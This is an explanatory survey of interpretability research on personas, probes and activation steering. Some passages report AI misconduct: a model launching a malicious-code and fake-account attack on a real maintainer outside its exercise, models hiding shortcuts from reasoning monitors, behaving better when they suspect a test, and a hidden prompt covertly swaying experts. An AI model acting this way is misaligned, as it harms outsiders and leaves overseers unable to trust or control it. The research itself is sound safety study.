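Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which can rotate the direction that separates true from false. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97 at layer 30 after persona fine-tuning and 0.58 at layer 56 after emergent misalignment. A probe trained on the original model could miss a real change or detect one that hadn't occurred, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

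However, a new probe may pick up some other property that separates the statements. To check for this, Sturgeon and colleagues also applied the original probe to the misaligned model. The original probe gave a lift of 0.48 for denial of atrocities, compared with 0.29 from the new probe, so retraining the probe had not created the effect.

Character training gave a less stable result. At layer 56, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was 0.201 with new probes and 0.04 with the original probe. When the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the trained model, the gap was 0.39. All three gaps are positive, but the largest is about ten times the smallest, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the calibration.

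A system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the researchers used the original probe on prompted models. This assumes that a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this assumption can fail. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, read each possible answer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and trained a probe on its activations. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. In this context, the probe scored the wrong answers above the right ones.

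The model probably still had the information that sound needs a medium, since it needs the right answer to give the opposite one. More likely, the probe had learned to detect the answer the context calls for. In the training questions, this was always the true answer, so they could not distinguish the two properties.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples. During longer role-play, its readings still reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. In one conversation the model talked about its own consciousness, and in another it described the power of chakras (energy centers in Indian spiritual traditions) and ended up calling itself a god. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the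 role.

These results seem to conflict with those for the historical personas, but the conditions differed. Gemma's context contained a conversation in which it had apparently already made the strange claims, whereas the system prompt only told Llama who it was. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which Gemma had apparently written, also had little effect on its readings. There were only a few conversations, and a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" has no agreed answer. The chakra questions are less open to dispute, and Gemma answered 77.8 percent of them correctly without the conversation and none after it.

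Lampinen and colleagues think the readings follow the role being played and don't interpret the reversals as changes in belief. Sturgeon and colleagues have some evidence that their probe doesn't simply detect what the persona would say. A separate probe distinguished the persona's beliefs from the rejected falsehoods with 95.2 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. But they don't report whether this holds over a long conversation in character.

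### Acting differently without believing differently

Even a perfect truth probe would leave the bank's question unanswered. A cautious adviser and a daring one can agree on every fact about shares and bonds and still recommend different portfolios, because they give different weight to losses. Similarly, the bank's prompt could change the advice from 70 percent shares to 30 percent without changing how the model represents the facts. An unchanged probe reading is therefore not evidence that the model's decision policy stayed the same.

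The same is true when a persona's decisions do rest on false beliefs. An actor who drinks "poison" on stage knows it is water and drinks it because the part requires it. A model playing a medieval physician could likewise recommend bloodletting even if its activations represented the treatment as useless, and a patient who followed that advice would still be bled.

The belief study is more informative about what happens when a user challenges the persona or asks it to reason from its errors. Even then, about a third of the persona-tuned models' answers were consistent with the false claim, so a low lift doesn't mean the role had no consequences. To learn about decisions, a researcher needs to probe for something closer to them, such as a trait or the choice itself.

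### Looking for a trait inside the model

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for empathy in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a line such as "You are a cynical person." or the baseline "You are a person." and then had it reply to posts from people seeking emotional support. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three components: expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the person's situation, and asking about it. In replies like these, warmth counts as behavior and not only wording.

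To find a direction for warmth, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 15 over 100 existing replies that expressed it, and subtracted the average over 100 that didn't. They found directions for the other two components in the same way. They then measured how far each persona shifted the activations from the baseline and how much of that shift lay along the three directions. If d is the average shift and d₃ is the part of it that the three directions can express, the share is

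|d₃|² / |d|².

The cynical persona lowered the warmth score by 0.39 to 0.74 points, depending on the model. Yet on average across personas, the three directions captured only 2.6 to 3.1 percent of the shift.

One reading is that the persona mainly changes the voice and vocabulary, which the classifier wrongly scores as a change in empathy. The other is that the directions don't capture the change, because a model can become less warm in ways that a contrast between two sets of 100 replies doesn't reveal. Ha and colleagues favor the second reading. The rest of the shift isn't random, since its five strongest patterns account for 27 to 30 percent of its variation, but nobody has identified what those patterns represent. They could be the part of empathy that the directions don't capture, or a consistent style.

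Three percent is also well above chance, since three random directions would be expected to capture less than 0.1 percent. The share uses squared lengths, so the part of the shift along the empathy directions is about 17 percent as long as the whole shift. A persona changes many things unrelated to empathy, so a small part of the shift could in principle produce the whole change in warmth.

Comparing personas with steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes, is more informative than the percentage. In Llama and Mistral, adding the warmth direction raised both the warmth score and the position of the activations along that direction. Personas often changed the score while moving the activations much less along the direction, which suggests that they work through some other mechanism. In Qwen, even steering barely moved the activations along the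 direction, so the comparison is of little use for that model. The researchers also took the directions from the last token of each reply but averaged the persona's activations over the whole reply, and this mismatch may have hidden some of the movement.

### Trait features and rewording

A direction found by contrasting two sets of texts may track particular words instead of the trait. Zhang, Wang and Su (*From Representations to Behaviors*, 2026) tested for this in an 8-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing.

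For each Big Five trait, the researchers used 500 pairs of sentences. Each pair describes one situation, with one sentence giving the reaction of a person high in the trait and the other the reaction of a person low in it. For example, someone with a project due by the end of the day either organizes the work or puts it off. The researchers looked for features that were active much more often in one group of sentences than in the other. They then had the sentences rewritten with different vocabulary and syntax and counted again how often the features were active.

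| Trait | Active in original sentences, high / low | Active in reworded sentences, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 |

After the rewording, all five features still passed the researchers' threshold of an 80-sentence difference. The conscientiousness feature did at least as well as before, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a few words. But the difference fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness, so those two features had probably responded partly to the phrasing.

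A feature that passes the check doesn't depend on one set of words, but it may still respond to any description of the trait, including a persona prompt. If "You are a cautious financial adviser" activated a feature for caution, the bank would learn only that the model had processed the sentence's meaning. It would be more useful to measure whether the feature is active when the model chooses between the portfolios, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test persona prompts this way.

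### Detecting the prompt instead of its effect

The persona's words stay in the context while the model answers, so information about them can reach the activations at every later token. The bank could therefore train a probe that always detects whether the cautious-adviser prompt is present, even if the model recommends shares to 70 percent of clients with or without it.

A probe labeled "risk aversion" may be detecting the instruction "be cautious," even if it is applied only to activations recorded while the model writes. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing a model's instructions from such activations without access to the prompt.

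Probes can also succeed by memorizing their training labels. The standard check comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang tested whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, reveal each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label.

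They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could learn nearly any set of labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

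Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, since some activations make it easier to identify the word and therefore to memorize its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48 percent on a random control task, which made it look unselective, although the researchers' other tests had indicated the opposite.

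A control that assigns random labels to words wouldn't reveal that a probe is only detecting a persona prompt. The control has to remove the specific shortcut the probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a useful example. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

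The bank could apply the same idea by running the model on many clients' questions, all with the cautious-adviser prompt, and training a probe to predict each recommendation from the activations at the end of the question. The prompt is the same in every run, so the probe can't succeed by detecting it. As a control, the bank would shuffle the recommendations among the clients and train again. It could then apply the original probe to the same clients without the prompt. If the scores moved toward shares for the clients whose recommendations also moved that way, the bank would have found an internal difference that at least tracks the decision.

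### Information that the model doesn't use

A property can be readable from the activations without affecting the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude models were told to think about something, such as aquariums. Every model represented the concept more strongly than usual. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its ordinary level by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the output. Most models also represented the concept more strongly than usual when told not to think about it. A probe for caution might likewise respond to a prompt that says "Don't be cautious."

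The trait features show how common unused information may be. One candidate feature for conscientiousness was active in 88.4 percent of the high-trait sentences and 9.6 percent of the low-trait ones, but strengthening or weakening it barely changed the model's answers. Psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features that distinguished high-trait from low-trait sentences, and judged that changing the feature produced a clear, coherent shift in the trait for only 138 of them.

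A linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, the linear probe ranked a success above a failure 64 percent of the time, while a small neural network did so 76 percent of the time. The activations held information in a form that a single direction couldn't capture. But a more flexible probe is also better at memorizing, so it needs a stricter control.

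Some recent work avoids part of the problem by probing for whether the model follows an instruction instead of for the instruction itself. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) found a direction in the model's representation of the input that predicts whether the response will comply. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025) found that internal states give somewhat better estimates than other methods of whether a model has followed an instruction, but that these estimates are still inadequate in more complex cases.

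*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) directly tests whether robot-control models are more likely to carry out instructions that a probe can read accurately from their activations. Training these models to follow instructions made the target of an instruction readable from their activations. The researchers then ran 36 instructions 20 times each and compared the probe's accuracy on the first camera frame with the robot's success rate. Instructions that the probe read more accurately were more likely to succeed. However, the improvements in probe accuracy from before to after training were only weakly correlated with the improvements in success rate (a correlation of 0.36, p = 0.081). The link is too weak for the probe to replace counting how often the robot carries out an instruction.

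## Changing the activations and watching the choices

Steering can show whether a difference that a probe detects affects the model's decisions, because researchers change the activations and count the resulting choices. But a change large enough to alter a choice may also alter the model's voice or damage its reasoning.

### How to build a direction and add it

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the procedure. An automated pipeline writes five instructions that call for a trait, five that call for its opposite, and a set of questions. The model answers the questions under each instruction, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait. The direction is the difference between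 the average activations of the two groups of answers.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang used this method to build a direction for altruism:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, for example about giving to charity or helping a coworker.
2. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions to put others first and five to put oneself first.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
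4. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over all the tokens of each answer, and then averaged the differences over the n pairs that remained:

v = (1/n) · Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ),

where Pᵢ comes from the altruistic answer and Nᵢ from the selfish one. While the model writes, they replace its activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + βv.

A positive β pushes the model toward altruism, a negative β pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged.

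The direction contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of answers. If the altruistic answers are also warmer in tone, v also contains warmth, and steering with it may change only the tone. The result may also depend on the text that supplies the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares three common choices: the prompt alone, the answer alone, and both together. A direction taken from prompts alone might represent the instruction more than the requested behavior.

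### Adding the direction and removing it

Suppose the bank finds that a cautious-adviser prompt cuts share recommendations from 70 to 30 percent, and then builds a direction for caution. Two tests would show whether the direction is involved in the prompt's effect.

In the addition test, the bank leaves out the prompt and adds the direction. If share recommendations fall toward 30 percent, and for the same clients as under the prompt, the direction can produce the same change. In the removal test, the bank keeps the prompt and cancels its effect along the direction. Let u be the direction scaled to length 1, and let m be the average value of h · u without the prompt. The bank replaces h with

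h′ = h + (m − h · u) u.

This intervention resets the activations along u to their usual value and changes nothing else. If the prompt lowered recommendations from 70 to 30 percent and the reset raises them to 62 percent, the reset has undone 32 of the 40 points, or 80 percent of the prompt's effect.

Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction would be a weaker test than the reset. If the prompt never moved the activations along u, h · u is already close to m, so the reset changes almost nothing. Subtracting a fixed amount of caution would still push the model toward shares, and the bank could mistake this for a return to the default.

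| Adding it changes the choices | Removing it restores the default | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction can produce the change, and the prompt's effect depends on it |
| Yes | No | The direction can produce the change, but the prompt also has another route |
| No | Yes | The prompt needs this direction and something else too |
| No | No | The direction is wrong or irrelevant, or the push is in the wrong layer or too weak |

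*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a looser version of the removal test. The conditioning signal is a user's wrong suggestion, and the direction is the average difference it makes to the activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers try adding this direction at several layers and strengths, both positive and negative, and keep the combination that most improves the right answer's lead over the suggested one. Subtracting exactly the average difference would cancel the suggestion's average effect at that token, but the combination that best corrects the answer may not do so. Changing the activations at one token also leaves the suggestion in the context, where the model can still draw on it as it writes.

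### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any push of this size would change the choices |
| A style-only direction | The voice contained in the direction changes the choices |
| The opposite direction | The choices change because the activations are abnormal, whichever way the push goes |
| A range of strengths | The result is an accident of one setting |
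| Checks of fluency and valid answers | The model no longer understands the question |

The bank could build a style-only direction from pairs of answers that recommend the same portfolio, one in a worried voice and one in a plain voice. If adding this direction reduces share recommendations as much as adding the caution direction does, the bank has no evidence that caution caused the reduction.

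*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why steering in the opposite direction also matters. The researchers examined whether a model hides self-preservation when it suspects a test. Without steering, Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a self-preservation score of 33.2 percent. Steering against test awareness and steering toward it both lowered the score, one to 22.4 percent and the other to 27.0 percent. If the researchers had tried only one direction, they could have reported that test awareness affects self-preservation. The model's results also varied a lot, so chance may explain part of both drops.

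Checking fluency can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues, who found the sparse features for the Big Five traits, also steered their 8-billion-parameter model with an ordinary difference of averages. The model had to give advice on realistic situations and pick one of the listed options. Steering toward neuroticism raised the share of high-neuroticism choices among valid answers from 21 to 93 percent, but it also cut the share of valid answers from 96 to 14 percent. High-neuroticism choices therefore fell from about 20 to 13 per 100 responses.

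None of these controls shows that a direction represents what its name suggests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features increased its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with scheming features. A researcher who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming makes a model more aware of being tested.

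*Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how steering the model's activations toward personas such as "cautious" and "analytical" made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Steering toward feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect, although one might expect a calm agent to be careful.

### Generous words and generous sums

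Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, in six games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no decision to make. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism direction at β = 3.

This is their clearest evidence of a change in decisions, because the other player can't respond. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish player may offer more. In the Trust Game, the amount sent triples and the other player decides how much to return, so a player may send more because it expects more back. Sun and Zhang found that directions for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others are partly separate, so a change in these two games could come from either one.

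Steering away from altruism worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but below that the model offered more in the Dictator and Ultimatum games. Selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the activations, or the model may already have been close to its most selfish at $15. Very strong steering in either direction also damaged the answers. Some switched between English and Chinese, and in others the stated reasoning didn't match the final choice.

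In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to repay. As the strength β rose from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings tripled, but the sum it offered rose by only half. This comparison is weakened by two problems. Answers deteriorate when β exceeds 3, so the researchers confined most of their analysis to values up to 3. The sum also can't exceed $100, so a model that already offered $67 could raise its offer by only about half.

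The results for forgiveness are harder to explain away because the researchers kept β between −3 and 3. In one version of the Trust Game, the other player had previously returned nothing. Steering toward forgiveness made the model write about rebuilding confidence and send a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties, mention the possible gain and send more. The judge rated the cautious answers as highly forgiving.

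A small investment isn't necessarily unforgiving, because someone can forgive a bad partner and still not want to lose money. But the model's choices also became less forgiving in a game where it could pay $5 to make a player who had taken too much lose $15, and caution doesn't easily explain that. Perhaps the direction drew the model's attention to the offense, since talk of restoring trust implies that the other player broke it.

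GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers that defined the directions, rated the steered answers and extracted the decisions from them. If it mistakes warm language for altruism, warmth becomes part of the direction and then raises the ratings. The dollar amounts are less vulnerable to this error because reading a sum from an answer takes little judgment. But the study reports no random or style-only directions for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the $40 increase came from altruism in particular. It also covers only one small model. Instructions to be altruistic moved the activations along the altruism direction, but the researchers didn't run the removal test, which would cancel that movement to see whether the giving stopped.

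### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, whatever it has become instead. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. With five prompts per role and 240 questions, each role produced 1,200 answers. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model fully adopted the role, and the researchers averaged their activations to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The axis is

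Assistant Axis = average for ordinary answers − average of the role vectors.

To test how steering affects role adoption, the researchers used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and economist. Models usually still call themselves an AI when playing such roles. When the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

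Answers to "Who are you?" show only a change in self-description. The evidence on behavior comes from 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and a persona likely to comply with it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they got the requests without a persona. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, and most of the reduction came from responses other than refusals. For example, Llama, playing a violent environmental extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering. With steering, it still engaged with the question but suggested a different course of action, boycotts and reports to regulators.

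Constant steering pushes every answer, including ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed for h · v. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 7, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

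This is close to a removal test, because the persona prompt stays in place while the activations return to a range typical of the Assistant. The result suggests that part of the persona's effect on what the model does depends on the activations leaving that range. But a 60 percent reduction would still leave 26 to 35 percent of answers harmful, far above the rate without a persona. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using the same kind of harmful prompts, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

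The axis measures distance from the Assistant but doesn't identify the new character. In Lu and colleagues' tests, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but "demon" led to more harmful answers. The bank's cautious and daring advisers might also have the same position on the axis but recommend different portfolios.

Lu and colleagues also steered models that had only been pre-trained. Steering them toward the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the idea, from the persona selection model, that the Assistant grew out of characters learned from human text.

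### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Any context can affect how a model behaves, including hints that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects such hints, safety tests will make it look better than it is. Researchers can't easily remove every hint, but they can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes changing Claude Mythos 5's activations along three directions, one of which comes from comparing a sentence about an AI undergoing a simulated test with a sentence about an AI having a conversation. As controls, the researchers built five directions from sentence pairs with no relevant meaning, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". They kept the changes small enough to have little effect on answer quality. Suppressing the three test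 directions led to modest increases in several kinds of misaligned behavior in simulated audits.

The model may have been behaving slightly better because it suspected a test. But Anthropic warns that the direction based on conversation may also make the model friendlier, which could by itself lead it to go along with more harmful requests. The control directions can't rule this out because they don't contain friendliness. Comparing three test directions helps somewhat, since they are unlikely to share all the same side effects.

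thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes another explanation from Anthropic's report on that earlier model, which had shown a similar effect. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, and it may do this with real users too. In that case, suppressing the representation removes a safeguard that the model would normally have, and the result doesn't reveal how it behaves outside tests.

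Such an experiment is easier to interpret when researchers already know how the model behaves in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during tests as it would in deployment. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers created the difference on purpose, and one that arises in ordinary training may be harder to remove.

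The effect also varies between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed test awareness, some open models became safer, while Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks twice as often. A model's statements about being tested are a poor substitute for such measurements. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model can represent that it is in a test while its outputs rarely mention it, and the representation doesn't reliably predict how strongly the outputs will reflect test awareness.

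Anthropic's report also describes a case where changing an internal state had a causal effect, but mostly on wording. On coding tasks in training, a version of Mythos 5 often represented that something would grade its work. Suppressing this representation made the model less likely to label minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the scores the model earned for its behavior. The researchers found that steering mainly affected how the model presented its solutions rather than their content, though they didn't measure the other effects.

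### Whether the prompt takes the same route

A steering direction that makes the bank's model recommend bonds shows one way to change the advice, but the cautious-adviser prompt may change it in another way.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared prompting and steering directly. They took answers written under a prompt that asked for a trait, ran the same text through the model without the prompt, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at each token to get the change the prompt makes. For sycophancy, this change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

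They measured the mismatch as the size of the difference between steering's change to the activations and the prompt's change, divided by the size of the prompt's change. Perfect imitation scores 0, and leaving the model alone scores 1. Methods that steer a single layer scored above 1 in that layer, but lower in later layers. So steering can make a model more sycophantic while moving its activations in at least one layer further from their prompted state than they were without steering.

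The standard difference of averages also performed poorly. At the same level of coherence as prompting, it scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for expressing the traits, depending on the model, while prompts scored 72 to 96. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a method that acts at every layer and sets its strength separately for each token. This method scored 84 to 96 and beat prompting on all three models. In the one case they show in detail, it matched the prompt's activations from layer 10 onward more closely than paraphrases of the prompt did. A trait prompt may therefore work largely through one direction per layer, applied with varying strength. But a single direction could not reproduce the effect of several kinds of formatting instruction.

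Prompts that name a particular person may also involve more than one direction. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). A name lets the model use what it knows about that person, and adding one direction may not supply that knowledge. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that prompting remains a strong baseline and can balance control and quality better.

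Most of these scores measure how strongly the text expresses a trait, but Zhang and colleagues base their comparison on choices. The table gives the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose the option associated with a high level of the trait. The feature column shows the result of strengthening or weakening one sparse feature.

| Trait | No intervention | Persona prompt, high / low | Feature, high / low |
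|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 76 / 61 | 78 / 63 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 86 / 82 | 90 / 83 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 57 / 21 | 66 / 40 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 22 / 13 | 44 / 10 |
| Openness | 52 | 62 / 40 | 54 / 52 |

For agreeableness, prompting the model and changing the feature had almost the same effect, as the addition test would require. For openness, the high and low prompts produced choices 21 points apart, but changing the feature moved them by less than 3 points, so the prompts probably worked through something else. A larger change to the feature might have narrowed that gap. For neuroticism, strengthening the feature more than doubled the high-trait choices, while the prompt for high neuroticism barely changed them, so the model could evidently make more neurotic choices than it did with this prompt.

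Even the match for agreeableness doesn't show that the prompt works through the feature, because different causes can produce similar percentages. To test that, Zhang and colleagues would have to keep the agreeable prompt, hold the feature at its usual level and see whether the choices returned to 71 percent. They would need to hold it there at every token, since Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that a prompt may act strongly at only a few.

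## What this means for trusting that a model follows its instructions

A bank that buys access to a commercial model usually can't read or change its activations, but it still has to decide whether to rely on the instructions it writes. Suppose the bank sells some of the funds that its investment assistant can recommend, and it adds the line "Do not favor our own products" to the system prompt. The bank could be wrong to trust the assistant in three ways:

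- The assistant promises impartial advice but recommends the bank's funds as often as before.
- It is impartial when it expects someone to check, and favors the bank's funds when it doesn't.
- Some other line in the prompt, perhaps one from the sales department, moves the recommendations toward the bank's funds, and the answers don't reveal it.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

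In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

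During that run, the model called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replays the run with simulated tools to test whether better information would have stopped the model. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

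It took about four edits on average for Mythos 5 to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The edits changed how the model answered questions about the attack but had no visible effect on whether it attacked.

These edits gave the model facts rather than orders. When the researchers also added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, but the explicit ban clearly had a large effect. Without that ban, the model had mostly failed to infer that it shouldn't attack an outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might obey them more reliably. Even so, 3 in 25 is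 an alarming rate for attacks on an outsider.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

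One possible explanation is that having to answer "Would this hurt anyone?" makes the model consider harm that it might otherwise ignore during a hacking task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, but a person who uses an AI coding assistant might well have such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is probably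 not the cause. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

Each explanation may be right for some runs. Either way, the bank would learn little by asking its assistant, "Would it be wrong to recommend our fund just because it is ours?" A correct answer shows that the model can apply the rule when someone raises it. The bank also needs to know whether the model applies the rule while advising a client about retirement.

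### Compliance that depends on being seen

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If these percentages are shares of all shortcuts taken, and the model attempted the same number of tasks, total shortcuts fell by about 46 percent while shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose by about 77 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would then have overstated the improvement and missed the increase in these unmentioned shortcuts.

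This is an effect of training, so it doesn't show what a prompt would do. A habit learned this way could persist under any system prompt, and the line "Do not take shortcuts" might reduce both kinds of shortcut, or neither. The case still matters for testing prompts because it shows that a model can mention a forbidden act much less often without reducing the act itself as much.

A prompt can cause a similar problem if the model behaves better when the context suggests it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem in a second experiment, which used 100 simulated hacking exercises that each named a permitted target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 percent and 0 percent of runs.

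The later models may have learned to respect the limits of a task. They were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was checking. Suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, can help answer that question, but it requires the ability to change the model's activations.

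### An instruction that the answers don't reveal

A model's recommendations can also depend on an instruction that its users never see. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much such an instruction could influence experts. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and recommend whether to continue a program that advised members of a fictional farming cooperative.

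The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and a hidden system prompt told it to argue for that option. The prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German website about AI.

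The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent's preference had no effect, they would have done so about half the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued for the alternative.

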